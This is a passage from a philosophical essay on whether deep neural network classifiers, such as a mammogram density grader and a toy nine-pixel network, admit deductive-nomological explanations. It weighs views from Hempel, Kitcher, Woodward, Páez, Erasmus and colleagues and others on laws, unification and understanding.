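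Páez grants that a true description of the model exists, but he places it in "World 3", the philosopher Karl Popper's name for the realm of abstract things such as theories and theorems. He thinks the description is "forever inaccessible to human subjects" there. This is hard to accept for a network stored in a 45-megabyte file on a hospital's server.

### From features to classes

$L_1$ would be easier to accept if a shorter law linked features of the image to classes. Páez argues that no deterministic law can do this, because no class of inputs will produce the correct decision every time, and repeated sampling sometimes produces a different decision. He writes that a bank that trains a model on features such as income, age and credit history has no guarantee that those features will generate the same predictions from the same inputs.

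It doesn't matter whether the network's output is correct, because that output is the explanandum either way. On repetition, Páez acknowledges a few pages later that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". He also describes there how the results of LIME, a method that tests random variations of an input to estimate which parts of it mattered, change when someone repeats the sampling. That variation is a weakness of LIME. If the bank trains a second model on the same features, that model may well treat the same applicant differently, but it is a different function with its own $L_1$.

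A fixed network can have a deterministic law that maps features to classes. The nine-pixel network classifies every image with a two-by-two white square anywhere in it as "dense", because the short deduction from the top right window works for any of the four windows. This statement is general and true, and it supports counterfactuals. It also follows from $L_1$, so it is derivative in the same sense as $L_1$.

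For the density network, we would like a law in terms that a radiologist uses. The network and the radiologist disagreed about 13% of the test set, so the most obvious candidate, that the network puts every image a radiologist calls dense in the dense half, is false. The same claim about most such images would be true, but it would not entail the grade of any single image. A more exact pattern of pixels might guarantee a grade, and finding one is a computational problem.

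### A theory of the subject matter

Some critics object that the network has no theory behind it. Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, follows the philosopher James Overton's account of scientific explanation, in which a theory justifies a model. The model describes kinds of things and individual things, and scientists compare its predictions with data. At least one of an explanation's premises has to be a law that comes from this model. Training produces a network's function directly from data and labels, without a theory that anyone could test and reject. Holmberg concludes that there is no model in the DN sense and that a network can't produce a scientifically valid explanation.

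On a second reading, the trained network itself serves as the law. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, agree that the theory and the deductive part of the explanation that depends on it are missing. But they treat the trained statistical model as equivalent to a law in the DN sense, or more cautiously as a "law under scrutiny". An expert looks at the evidence the network provides for a classification, such as similar images, and judges whether to accept it. None of the nine papers they reviewed contained a complete explanation from theory to data.

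The two readings differ less than they seem to, because in both the law is supposed to concern what the images show. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, makes this explicit by writing out a network's prediction as an argument. Applied to breast density, it runs:

- The input describes the breast correctly.
- The density of the breast depends on the input as the function $f$ specifies.
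- So the output describes the breast correctly.

Beisbart asks whether the second premise is a law in the case of weather forecasts. He discusses 32 networks that forecast the weather only slightly less well than a leading conventional model, although their developers used almost no meteorology. The programmers of a conventional simulation put in the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, so its premises contain laws. Beisbart argues that nobody can tell whether the function a typical network computes breaks down into laws of nature.

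Beisbart considers one apparent exception, in which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of bodies in the solar system. He describes the case as "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built Newton's second and third laws into the network's design.

Beisbart's premise and $L_1$ contain the same function, but his premise is about the density of the breast, while $L_1$ is about the network's output. When the network misgrades a fatty breast as dense, his premise is false and $L_1$ is still true. So his doubts, and Holmberg's, count against using the network to explain why a woman's breasts are dense, but not against deducing the network's output, which doesn't require a theory of breasts.

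The fact that the function was learned from data doesn't count against it either. Kepler worked out his laws from observations, decades before Newton had a theory that entailed them. Still, on Hempel and Oppenheim's account, Kepler's statements are laws because Newton's theory entails them, so Holmberg is right that some theory has to entail $L_1$. If we are explaining the network's output, that would be a theory of computers.

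### Rules, arithmetic, hardware and training

The developers chose the largest-score rule. They could instead have had the program report a breast as dense whenever the two dense classes had a combined probability above 30%, to miss fewer dense breasts. Since the rule could have been different, it has content, and it supports counterfactuals: if another class had scored highest, the program would have output that class. But the rule refers to one program. If we extend it to every program whose last step selects the largest score, it becomes true by definition. The rule is therefore in much the same position as $L_1$ and $L_0$.

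Truths of arithmetic meet every formal requirement for a law. They are general, cover unlimited cases and refer to no particular object. Hempel and Oppenheim even count statements that are true by their meaning alone, such as "A rose is a rose", as lawlike. But their definition of explanation requires the laws, taken together, to have factual content. Arithmetic can appear in the deduction as long as it isn't the only law.

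The chip is governed by physical laws, which count as laws by anyone's standard. A physicist who knew the state of every transistor could in principle deduce from them which grade would appear on the screen. Páez objects that nobody could match the physical events to the mathematical operations in the network. That seems wrong, because chip designers decide which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1, and programmers inspect the contents of memory every day.

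He has a better argument, taken from the philosopher Juan Durán, that each run of a program involves different physical elements of the computer. A deduction from the state of the transistors on Tuesday would not cover a second run on Wednesday, or a run on another hospital's machine, even with the same network and image. $L_1$ covers all of these runs. Erasmus and colleagues seem to accept this, since Páez says they take the hardware as given and work with the architecture.

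Regularities of training look more like the laws of a science. Räz describes several that still lack a full explanation. Deep networks often do well on images outside their training set, even though they have so many parameters that one would expect them to memorise the training data and fail on anything new. The usual training procedure also tends to find weights close to the best possible, though theory doesn't rule out its getting stuck at much worse ones. The first regularity is statistical in two ways, because a network's success rate is a statistic and the regularity concerns how often networks have a high one.

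Scaling laws are a quantitative example. They relate a network's average error, or loss, to its size or the amount of training data, often in the form

$$\text{loss} \approx a N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, doubling the number of parameters would reduce the loss by about 7%. The form is general, but researchers fit the constants to a particular family of networks and a particular kind of data, so whether a given scaling law is a law or a summary depends on how far it holds beyond the networks they measured.

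This hardly matters for the deduction, because even an exact scaling law would fix only the average loss, not the output for any one image. If the average loss on two images is 0.5, the losses could be 0.1 and 0.9 or the other way round. The same goes for the regularities that Räz describes.

Given the training images, their labels, the starting weights and every random choice, the training program determines the final weights and, through them, every output. But a general statement of what the training program does has the same standing as $L_0$, which describes what a program does with numbers.

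### Mathematics or physics

The status of $L_0$ and $L_1$ depends on what "the network" means. If it means a mathematical function, $L_1$ only specifies which function, and the conclusion that $f_c(I)$ is larger than the other scores is a theorem. It would be true even if nobody had ever built a computer or taken a mammogram. The deduction doesn't concern an event, and it fails two of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions because it has no empirical content and needs no law.

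But "the network" can also mean the installed system, a machine that displayed a grade one morning after someone gave it an image. The theorem alone does not entail that event. We also need the premise that the machine computes the function.

Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out, in another context, that nobody can derive the weight of a water molecule from the weights of its atoms without a law that relates them. We expect the molecule's weight to be the sum, but that is an empirical generalisation, and relativity shows that it isn't strictly correct. It is also an empirical generalisation that a chip, when it receives electrical patterns that stand for two numbers, returns a pattern that stands for their sum. This too is only nearly correct, because computers round.

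Perhaps an explanation can leave the extra premise unstated. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, allowed for explanations that omit laws or facts. For example, we say that a lump of butter melted because someone put it in a hot frying pan, without adding that butter melts above a certain temperature. He thought such an explanation incomplete "in a rather harmless sense". He compared it to a proof that skips steps, and warned that the gaps in a proof are sometimes crucial.

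Leaving out the machine premise may be harmless in conversation, since everyone assumes that computers compute. But if the question is whether the deduction contains a law, we can't leave it out, because it is the only general premise with empirical content. Written in full, the argument becomes:

- $M$: Whenever a machine of this design runs the program under conditions $K$, with stored weights $w$ and an image $x$, it returns the class $k$ for which $F_k(w, x)$ is largest.
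- $C_1$: The image was $I$, with pixel values $p_1, \dots, p_n$.
- $C_2$: The stored weights were $w^*$.
- $C_3$: Conditions $K$ held.
- $E$: The machine returned class $c$.

$M$ combines the largest-score rule with $L_0$, read as a claim about machines. Without conditions $K$, $M$ would be false, since every machine eventually breaks down. Buijsman (2026) similarly says in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that a machine gives the same answers as the abstract system as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware doesn't malfunction.

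The conditions $K$ have to refer to things that an engineer can check independently, such as the chip's temperature and voltage, the memory's error reports and the software version. If $K$ just said "no malfunction", and that meant only that the machine returns the right class, $M$ would be true by definition, and so mathematical rather than empirical. With independently checkable conditions, $M$ could fail a test, and it supports counterfactuals about other images and other weights. It also follows, at least in principle, from the laws of physics and the design of the machine, so it is a derivative law by the relaxed standard that admits Galileo's law, which also has a condition, that air resistance is negligible.

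The weaker premise "On this occasion the machine returned the class with the largest score" also yields $E$, given the weights, the pixels and some arithmetic, but it is a singular statement, so the argument would contain no law. The argument would also come close to the flaw in Erasmus and colleagues' sketch, because the calculation shows that the class with the largest score is $c$, and the premise then states the event we wanted to explain.

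On the physical reading, the weights are particular facts, like the pixels, rather than laws. The law in the deduction is a claim about a type of machine, and almost nobody who asks why the network output a particular class doubts that claim.

### Networks as abstract objects

Buijsman prefers to read the network as a mathematical function. Erasmus and colleagues apply a causal model of explanation to the density network, calling its convolutions causal processes and the signals between its nodes causal interactions. Buijsman replies that the causal processes take place on the chip and are distinct from the network. Textbooks introduce a machine learning system as a function that training fits to pairs of inputs and outputs, and people who want to understand the system want to understand that function.

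He draws a second argument from the philosophy of software. A program isn't the same thing as any of its copies or runs. Someone made it for a purpose, so it has a standard of correctness, and a machine can fail to run it properly. When that happens, we blame the machine or the code and don't conclude that the specification was different all along. On this view, software is an abstract artefact, which people create but which has no location in space.

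If the network is abstract, nothing in it causes anything. Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output could have been different if the input had been different, and the function could have been different if the training data had been. For example, facial recognition systems used to be much less accurate for people with dark skin. Developers traced this to training data of mostly light-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably once the data became more representative.

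Counterfactuals are awkward in mathematics because mathematical truths, such as 2 + 2 = 4, could not have been false. Buijsman takes up a proposal by Baron and colleagues, who make sense of such statements using impossible worlds, imagined situations in which a mathematical truth is false. Counterfactuals about a network's inputs hardly need impossible worlds, because we can find out what the output would have been for a darker image by evaluating the same function at another point, most easily by running the program.

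A more serious difficulty is direction. We explain the output by the input and never the input by the output, but equations can be read both ways. Baron and colleagues answer that a change of input fixes the new output, whereas a change of output is compatible with many different inputs. The nine-pixel network bears this out. A window value of 0 can come from a sum of 0, −1 or −2, so nobody can work back from it to the pixels. (In the deterministic systems of physics that Hempel had in mind, the state at one time fixes earlier states as well as later ones.)

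Buijsman doesn't think this is enough. The philosopher Marc Lange has argued that the indeterminacy tends to disappear once we fill in the details of a case. For example, if the window had not broken, the most likely reason would be that nobody threw the stone. The problem is worse for networks, because researchers have built tools that take a desired output and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Once someone has defined "nearest", there can be a single answer, and then the input depends on the output just as the output depends on the input.

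Buijsman himself uses the order of execution to explain why the pixels account for the grade and not the reverse. A program has to process the input before it reaches the output. Overwriting the output during a run leaves the input as it was, while a change to the input carries through to the output. This is plausible, but execution is a sequence of events in a machine, and Buijsman says himself that we can rely on the asymmetry of causation in the concrete implementations. So although his account begins by setting the machine aside, it still depends on the machine to explain the asymmetry.

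Some explanations about networks do seem to be purely mathematical. Buijsman gives the example of a theorem that a risk test can't in general satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once when two groups have different rates of a disease. The theorem explains why developers who make a system fair by one definition find it unfair by another. This explanation involves no program or order of execution, so its direction must come from something else. Buijsman accepts that there may be no single account of where it comes from.

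Räz also thinks that networks call for both scientific and mathematical explanations, and his discussion of theorems shows where the two connect. According to one well-known theorem, neural networks of a certain type can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. The theorem is true, but it explains little about a network in use, because it may assume a design that nobody builds and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Räz suggests that such results explain how networks could possibly succeed, but not how they actually do. Deducing a single grade is less difficult, because an engineer can check whether a hospital's machine satisfies $M$, and it usually will.

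## Whether a valid deduction is enough to explain

If "the network" means the installed machine, the deduction of a density grade has true premises and contains a law, so it meets Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions. But since the 1960s philosophers have collected arguments that meet these conditions and don't seem to explain their conclusions, and neural networks provide new examples.

### Shadows, spells and a red apple

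A ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun is 45° above the horizon. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's position and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's position and the same law. That deduction is just as valid, but it doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), credits the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger with the challenge of accounting for this asymmetry.

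The nine-pixel network has the same problem. Suppose the network scores image $I$, and someone then smudges the image's top right corner. We know the weights, the other eight pixels and the score of 0.6 for "dense", but not the value $x$ of the smudged pixel.

- The score is $2h - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the average $h$ is 0.5 and the four window values add up to 2.
- The other three windows don't contain the smudged pixel, and each of them has the value 0.
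- So the top right window has the value 2, which means that $x + 1 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 2$ and $x = 1$.

The deduction that the pixel under the smudge must be white has true premises and needs the candidate laws in lines 2 to 4 of the original table, but the score doesn't explain why the pixel is white. In a real mammogram, the explanation would involve breast tissue and X-rays. Hempel left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, and the smudged pixel suggests that some can't.

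In some cases a shadow does seem to help explain a height. Kitcher discusses one from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a builder chose a tower's height to get a shadow of a certain length. Kitcher replies that the full explanation would cite the builder's plan and how well the builder carried it out, and that the shadow's length only gives us information about the plan. Similarly, if a programmer chose the nine pixels to get a score of 0.6, her intention explains the white corner, but nobody chooses the pixels of a mammogram this way.

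Other counterexamples involve irrelevant premises. In one, a magician casts a spell over some table salt. The deduction is that all hexed salt dissolves in water, this sample is hexed, and someone put it in water, so it dissolved. The general premise is true and the deduction needs it, but the spell had nothing to do with why the salt dissolved. Kitcher traces the example to Henry Kyburg, and Wesley Salmon made it well known.

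We can construct a similar example with image $I$. The nine-pixel network classifies every image with a two-by-two white square and a black bottom left pixel as "dense". Image $I$ has both features, so we can deduce its class. But the bottom left pixel is as irrelevant as the magician's spell, because the white square is enough on its own.

The full calculation in the table also contains irrelevant premises, at least as an explanation of the class. It derives the class from the exact score, so it uses all five black pixels. Turning any one of four of them white would raise the score for "dense" from 0.6 to 1.1, but none of the five matters for the class. Hempel and Oppenheim required the laws to be necessary for the deduction, but didn't require everything in the premises to make a difference to the event.

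A more technical objection concerns the formal definition of explanation that Hempel and Oppenheim gave for a simple logical language. In 1961 Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague proved that this definition lets almost any law "explain" almost any fact. For example, the law that all metals conduct electricity can be used to "explain" why a certain apple is red. A crude way is to add the premise "If this spoon conducts electricity or isn't a metal, the apple is red". The premise is true because the apple is red, and together with the law it entails that the apple is red.

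Hempel and Oppenheim had blocked this trick. They required that one could establish the particular premise by observations that are compatible with the law and don't already entail the conclusion. In this case one would have to observe either that the apple is red or that the spoon is a metal that doesn't conduct, which contradicts the law. The 1961 proof gets around the requirement by weakening the law first. Let $Fx$ mean that $x$ conducts electricity or isn't a metal, $Gx$ that $x$ is round, and $Hx$ that $x$ is red. With $b$ for the spoon and $a$ for the apple, the argument is

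$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(Fx \lor (Gy \rightarrow Hy)\big),\quad (Fb \lor \neg Ga) \rightarrow Ha \;\therefore\; Ha.$$

The general premise follows from the law about metals, because $Fx$ is true of everything. The particular premise is again true because the apple is red. Applied to the spoon and the apple, the general premise implies that $Fb$ is true, the apple isn't round, or the apple is red. In the first two cases the particular premise implies that the apple is red, so it is red in every case. This time one could establish the particular premise without looking at the apple's colour, by finding that the spoon is a metal that doesn't conduct and that the apple is round. The finding about the spoon would refute the original law, but not the weakened one.

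The deduction of a density grade contains no contrived premise like this, so the proof is not a direct objection to it. But the proof does show that having the right logical form doesn't guarantee that a deduction explains its conclusion.

### What would have changed the output

The philosopher James Woodward proposed a remedy in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, an explanation must show how the outcome would have changed if someone had altered the things it cites. Sawing two metres off the flagpole would shorten the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a wall would not change the pole. The salt would have dissolved without the spell too. Buijsman applies a similar idea to networks as mathematical functions, proposing to replace causes with counterfactual dependence.

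The nine-pixel network gives the right results on this test. Turning the top right pixel black changes the class, but editing the score in the computer's memory leaves the pixel white. The test also excludes the black pixels from the explanation, because the class doesn't depend on them.

Changing one thing at a time isn't always enough. In an image with nine white pixels, every window has the value 2, so the score for "dense" is 3.6 and the score for "not dense" is −1.5. The middle pixel belongs to all four windows, but even if it turns black, "dense" still scores higher, at 1.6 to −0.5. Changing any single pixel leaves the image's class the same, although turning all nine black would change it. So we need to consider combinations of changes, and a mammogram has too many to try one by one. Computer scientists have a formal test of relevance that avoids trying them all. They look for a set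 of pixels that guarantees the output whatever values the other pixels have.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that Woodward's account may help with irrelevance and other problems, but they don't make it a requirement. They object that it includes pragmatic elements, since Woodward asks for explanations that are deeper or more satisfying than a DN deduction. In their view, such virtues make one explanation preferable to another but shouldn't decide whether a phenomenon is explainable. Once an explanation exists, they would make it easier to understand by adding information about what would change the output.

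This is a fair response to the demand for depth, but not to the rest of Woodward's account. Whether the pole would get shorter if the shadow did doesn't depend on what anyone finds satisfying. Páez adds that the indefeasibility thesis can't be a reason to reject Woodward's account if the thesis is in doubt.

They also miss the hardest version of the hexed salt example. They consider adding claims about hexed salt to an explanation that already contains the law that all salt dissolves, and conclude that the result is a worse explanation but still an explanation. They correctly reject replacing that law with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", because this premise is false. But in Kyburg's example the only law is "all hexed salt dissolves", which is true, and none of the four conditions excludes it.

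They add that an accurate network's complexity is not irrelevant in the way that magic is. This holds for the network as a whole, since its developers had good reasons to include many layers. But parts of the calculation can be irrelevant to a particular output, as the black pixels are.

### What the indefeasibility thesis proves

Something is defeasible if adding to it can undo it. According to Erasmus and colleagues' indefeasibility thesis, adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. They allow that the longer explanation may be worse, even bad, and claim only that it is still an explanation.

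For DN explanations they argue as follows. Suppose that $x$ follows from a law $L$ and some observations $O$. Now replace $L$ with several laws that together entail it. The conclusion still follows:

$$L_1, \dots, L_n \vdash L \quad\text{and}\quad L, O \vdash x, \quad\text{so}\quad L_1, \dots, L_n, O \vdash x,$$

where $\vdash$ means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left. In the example of the steel bearing, we could replace the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals with detailed laws about the force on a ferromagnetic body, together with the laws of motion. The new premises are harder to follow, but they are still laws and the deduction is still valid.

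If each step of a calculation is valid, the whole calculation is valid, whether it fills one page or 36 million. A network's output therefore follows from its weights, however many weights it has.

However, the argument assumes that the short version was an explanation. If deducing the flagpole's height from its shadow explains nothing, it still explains nothing when a physicist replaces the law that light travels in straight lines with the theory of electromagnetism. And replacing a law can introduce the very defect that the critics have in mind. "All salt dissolves" follows from two other general statements:

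- $L_1$: All hexed salt dissolves.
- $L_2$: All unhexed salt dissolves.

By the argument above, we can replace the original law with these. But the deduction for a hexed sample doesn't need $L_2$, and without it we have Kyburg's example. Hempel and Oppenheim had noticed a related problem, which Kitcher recalls: any law follows from the conjunction of itself and any other law, but deriving it this way doesn't explain it. We could require explanations to use only more fundamental laws, but then we would need an account of what makes one law more fundamental than another.

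Another difficulty is that nobody has a short explanation of the density network's outputs to start from. Erasmus and colleagues don't strictly need one, because the four conditions don't mention length, so a deduction with eleven million weights can meet them directly. But then the claim that the outputs are explainable depends on the four conditions being enough for an explanation, and the flagpole and hexed salt examples cast doubt on that.

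According to Páez, the thesis that opaque systems are explainable is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, since something produced every output, and false if it means that we can always state a true explanation. Erasmus and colleagues themselves reject the trivial reading, since people who call for explainable AI want an account that someone can give. Páez's argument against the second reading depends on his claims that nobody can verify the weights and that a trained network contains no laws. Neither claim holds for a network whose weights are public, so his argument doesn't refute the thesis in this case. The counterexamples are more damaging because they apply even when every premise is true and known.

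### Whether eleven million weights can unify

Kitcher proposed a different way to separate explanations from mere deductions. He holds that a deduction explains only if it belongs to the set of deductions that best unifies what the scientific community believes, so we can't judge an explanation by itself. He calls this set the explanatory store, written $E(K)$, where $K$ stands for the community's beliefs.

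To compare sets of deductions, he counts argument patterns. A pattern is a deduction with letters in place of some terms and instructions for filling them in. For example, a pattern from genetics includes the line "Organisms homozygous for $A$ develop $P$", where $A$ stands for a version of a gene and $P$ for a trait. A set of deductions unifies better if it reaches more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, meaning ones with stricter conditions on how the letters can be filled in. Stringency matters because a pattern like "if $p$ then $q$; $p$; therefore $q$" fits almost anything, so it doesn't unify the deductions that share it.

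This helps with the spell because a pattern that mentions hexing covers only hexed salt, whereas "all salt dissolves" also covers the rest. It also works in mathematics, where nothing causes anything. Kitcher's example is the theory of groups, which are sets with an operation similar to multiplication. For finite groups, we can start from the existence of inverses and of an element that acts like the number 1, and prove that division always has a single answer. We can also start from division and prove that these elements exist. Mathematicians treat the inverses as more basic. Kitcher's reason is that only the first proof also works for infinite groups.

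*ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) uses this theory against the indefeasibility thesis (ANN stands for artificial neural network). Prasetya agrees that the thesis is true on the DN model. But complexity matters on Kitcher's model, because a theory explains more if it derives many phenomena from little. Newton's laws account for planets, projectiles and tides. The density network only grades breast images, and deriving its grades requires a premise for every weight. Prasetya grants that the premises are stringent, since only pixel values can fill the places for the input, but there are far too many of them and they cover too little. He acknowledges that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but considers this a clear case.

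Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that describing one network in detail may unify very little. They reply that deductions from a less unifying set still count as explanations but advance our understanding less. They also reply that research on AI does unify. The ResNet-18 architecture can sort many kinds of images, and gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights during training, works for many kinds of network.

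Kitcher's text contradicts the claim that less unifying deductions still explain. He writes that to be an acceptable ideal explanation, a derivation "must belong to the explanatory store", which is the set of derivations that best unifies our beliefs. When he calls a set of derivations acceptable relative to $K$, he means only that every step is valid and every premise belongs to $K$, and the deduction from hexed salt passes that test. Erasmus and Brunet instead take a derivation to be acceptable if it belongs to some set that unifies our beliefs. If belonging to a less unifying set were enough, the flagpole's shadow would explain its height, and Kitcher's theory could no longer answer the old counterexamples.

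Prasetya may still be wrong about the network. He counts kinds of premises, and treats the information about each weight as a separate kind. Kitcher counts patterns of derivation, and a pattern can use letters as placeholders for the weights. The premise $L_0$, which covers every ResNet-18, whatever its weights, belongs to such a pattern: take a file of weights and an image, do the architecture's arithmetic, and select the class with the largest score. Similarly, an astronomer who calculates the motion of a million stars needs a million masses, but she uses the same laws for every star.

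Prasetya anticipates a reply that joins all the premises into one long conjunction, and rightly rejects it as a trick. Leaving the weights blank is different, because the result also applies to other networks. Even in the nine-pixel network, the tedious calculation unifies more. With the pixels left blank, the table provides a single pattern for all 512 black-and-white images, while the much shorter deduction from a two-by-two white square works for only 95.

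Prasetya also judges the network's premises on their own, whereas Kitcher's criterion applies to everything the community believes. The outputs of computer programs are among the facts that science has to account for, and a general pattern for deriving them from programs, inputs and properties of machines seems worth having. So the deduction of a density grade may well belong to the explanatory store. It would belong there because of what Erasmus and Brunet say about shared architectures, and not because every deduction counts. (Gradient descent is less help. It accounts for how networks get their weights, which is a different explanandum.)

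Kitcher left open how to weigh the number of patterns against their stringency and the range of conclusions, so nobody can calculate which set of patterns unifies best. He also did not try to measure how easily people can follow a derivation. A derivation can fit a pattern that unifies a great deal and still take 57 years to check by hand.

### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues think that researchers who say a network is too complex to explain usually mean that it is too complex to understand. Drawing on recent philosophy of science, they claim that understanding requires an explanation and also something more, which depends on the person. For the philosopher Henk de Regt, this includes the ability to see a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A developer may have this ability when a radiologist doesn't. So an explanation can be too complex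 for people to understand and still be an explanation.

Someone could check every line of the nine-pixel network's table and find no mistake, yet not know what would happen if the white square moved to another corner. Someone else might see at once that the class would stay the same. Both have a valid deduction, but only the second person has what de Regt describes.

Pragmatic theories of explanation deny that explanation and understanding can be separated so neatly, because they make an explanation's success depend on its audience. Erasmus and colleagues answer that if understanding requires an explanation, it doesn't follow that every explanation produces understanding. They are right that it doesn't follow, but a pragmatist can accept the premise too. If an explanation is by definition something that produces understanding in an audience, then it is trivially true that understanding requires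 one. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't refute anyone who rejects it. Prasetya thinks there is also an objective kind of understanding, which consists in organising beliefs efficiently and doesn't depend on anyone's psychology.

For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They classify types of interpretation in three pairs. The table applies their definitions to the density network. The examples of white tissue and of the pixels in one mammogram are theirs.

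| Kind | What the new explanation does | Mammogram example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Changes every part, including the explanandum | Replace an unexplained variable $v$ with "radiologically white tissue" throughout |
| Partial | Keeps the explanandum and changes the premises or the deduction | Derive the same grade from the same weights and pixels in fewer steps |
| Global | Covers all the outputs | State what makes the network grade any mammogram as dense |
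| Local | Covers only some of the outputs that the original covered | State which pixels led the network to grade one mammogram as dense |
| Approximate | Uses a simpler function with similar outputs | Use a small decision tree whose grades usually match the network's |
| Isomorphic | Uses an equivalent description in another form | Use a decision tree whose grades always match the network's |

A simple linear model that imitates the network's scores for images close to one mammogram is both local and approximate. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a region is brighter than a certain value, in which each answer determines the next question. Erasmus and colleagues note that a tree that closely matches a useful network tends to be very large, so it may be no easier to understand than the network.

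Two kinds of interpretation need a condition that the typology doesn't supply. One is total interpretation, which can produce an explanation about something the network didn't respond to. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that we could replace an explanation about white areas with one about dense tissue, if we can justify the substitution. We can't justify it for a misgraded fatty breast, because the network responded to something in the image that wasn't dense tissue.

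An approximate interpretation can fail the factivity condition. If $g$ is a simpler function that only resembles the network function $f$, then "the network's scores are $g_k(x)$" is false. We can repair this by stating the size of the error. Suppose it is true that, for every class $k$ and every image in some range,

$$|f_k(x) - g_k(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

If $g_c(I)$ is more than $2\varepsilon$ larger than every other score that $g$ gives to $I$, then $f_c(I)$ must be the network's largest score for $I$. Suppose the simple model gives the four classes scores of 0.3, 1.1, 2.6 and 0.9, each within 0.5 of the network's score. The network's score for the third class is then at least 2.1 and its other scores are at most 1.6, so the third class has the highest score. This is a valid deduction from a true premise about an approximation. But the premise requires a proof that the bound holds over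 the whole range, which a close match on a sample of images doesn't provide.

In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the debate, Beisbart and Räz (2022) find the division between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". They point out that computer scientists who work on interpretability want to understand an algorithm and its behaviour, and don't usually start with an explanation they find hard to follow. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two terms as equivalent and define both in terms of understanding.

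They are right about how people use the words, but that doesn't settle whether the long deduction explains anything. They also describe a dilemma that is harder to avoid, in which explanations of deep networks are either too complicated to use or so simplified that they are false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom they and Páez both cite, goes further and says that such explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would just be the original model. Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring explanations to be true, while allowing understanding to rely on models that are partly false.

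Rudin's argument works for an explanation that imitates the whole network, but a DN explanation only has to entail one output. The statement that the nine-pixel network classifies every image with a two-by-two white square as "dense" is true and much shorter than the calculation. It doesn't reproduce the network, since it gives no scores and doesn't cover images without such a square. An explanation of a single output can therefore be simpler than the complete model without being false. Such an explanation may be hard to find for a mammogram, but Rudin's argument doesn't rule it out.

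### Understanding as successful use

Páez would give up the word "explanation" and talk about understandable AI instead. He treats understanding as an ability. People understand a system if they can use what they know about it successfully, for example by predicting how it will respond to a new case, repairing it, or saying what would have changed the result. He borrows de Regt's example of a student who knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand how.

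Judging an explanation by what it enables people to do has a practical advantage over arguing about the nature of explanation, because we can test it. We can show a radiologist new mammograms, ask what grade the network will give each one, and count the correct answers. We can use different tests for different users, since a developer who has to repair the network needs different abilities from a patient.

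Páez recommends surrogate models for most users. These are simpler models that approximate the network, such as short lists of rules or small decision trees. He admits that they are false but, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, thinks they can be "true enough" for a purpose. He prefers a model of the whole system to statements about single cases. A patient who is told that the grade would have been different with darker pixels learns how to change the grade, but not why the change has that effect.

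One of his examples doesn't support this very well. He describes rule lists that predict a patient's risk of stroke about as accurately as some more complex methods. But the researchers trained these lists directly on patient data, and a hospital could use one in place of a complex model. The rules would then be the system itself, and nobody would need to accept a false description of it. The example is a good argument for using simple systems, but it doesn't support explaining a complicated one with a model that is only true enough.

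Successful use may also be too easy. A radiologist who has the density network on her computer can answer any question about a different image by editing the mammogram and running the program again. Her answers will all be correct even if she has no idea why the grade changes. Páez could exclude this case by adopting de Regt's condition that she recognise consequences without exact calculation. The test would then depend on how she gets her answers as well as whether they are correct.

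Conversely, someone can succeed most of the time with a false account. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 95% of mammograms would help a radiologist anticipate most grades, and by Páez's standard she would understand the network fairly well. But in the other 5% of cases, the surrogate predicts a different grade from the one the patient received, so it can't explain her grade. Even when the surrogate and the network agree, they may reach the grade in different ways. A developer who wants a general idea of the network can tolerate this, but an auditor who has to establish why the network put one woman's mammogram in the dense half needs true premises. Understanding in Páez's sense is a sensible aim alongside explanation, but it can't always replace explanation.

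In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) ask what explanations of networks could contribute to science. They list Páez among the critics who think "explanation" is largely the wrong word for the outputs of these methods, and Erasmus and colleagues among the optimists. They take a middle position, arguing that a map of important pixels usually isn't an explanation in itself but can help researchers find one, whether by laws or by mechanisms, if they treat the map as a claim to test.

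They compare this with the history of scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, but for more than a hundred years the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures: boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective. The discovery also led to cheap synthetic vitamin C. On this view, an explanation is valuable because people can use it to decide what to do when a reliable method stops working.

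A deduction from the weights gives only part of an explanation. If the network misgraded a group of mammograms, the deduction would reproduce each mistake but wouldn't show what the images had in common. Boge and Mosig describe an experiment that addresses this kind of question. Particle physicists suspected that a network had learned to use a certain physical quantity, so they removed the information about it from the data. The network's performance collapsed, which was good evidence that it had relied on that quantity, but the result didn't show how the network computed it.

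Someone could do the same with breast density, for example by giving all the mammograms the same average brightness before training. If the classifier's agreement with radiologists then fell sharply, brightness would be a plausible part of the explanation. That result would also suggest testing whether brightening a mammogram, with no other change, raises its density grade.

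## Proofs that certain pixels guarantee the output

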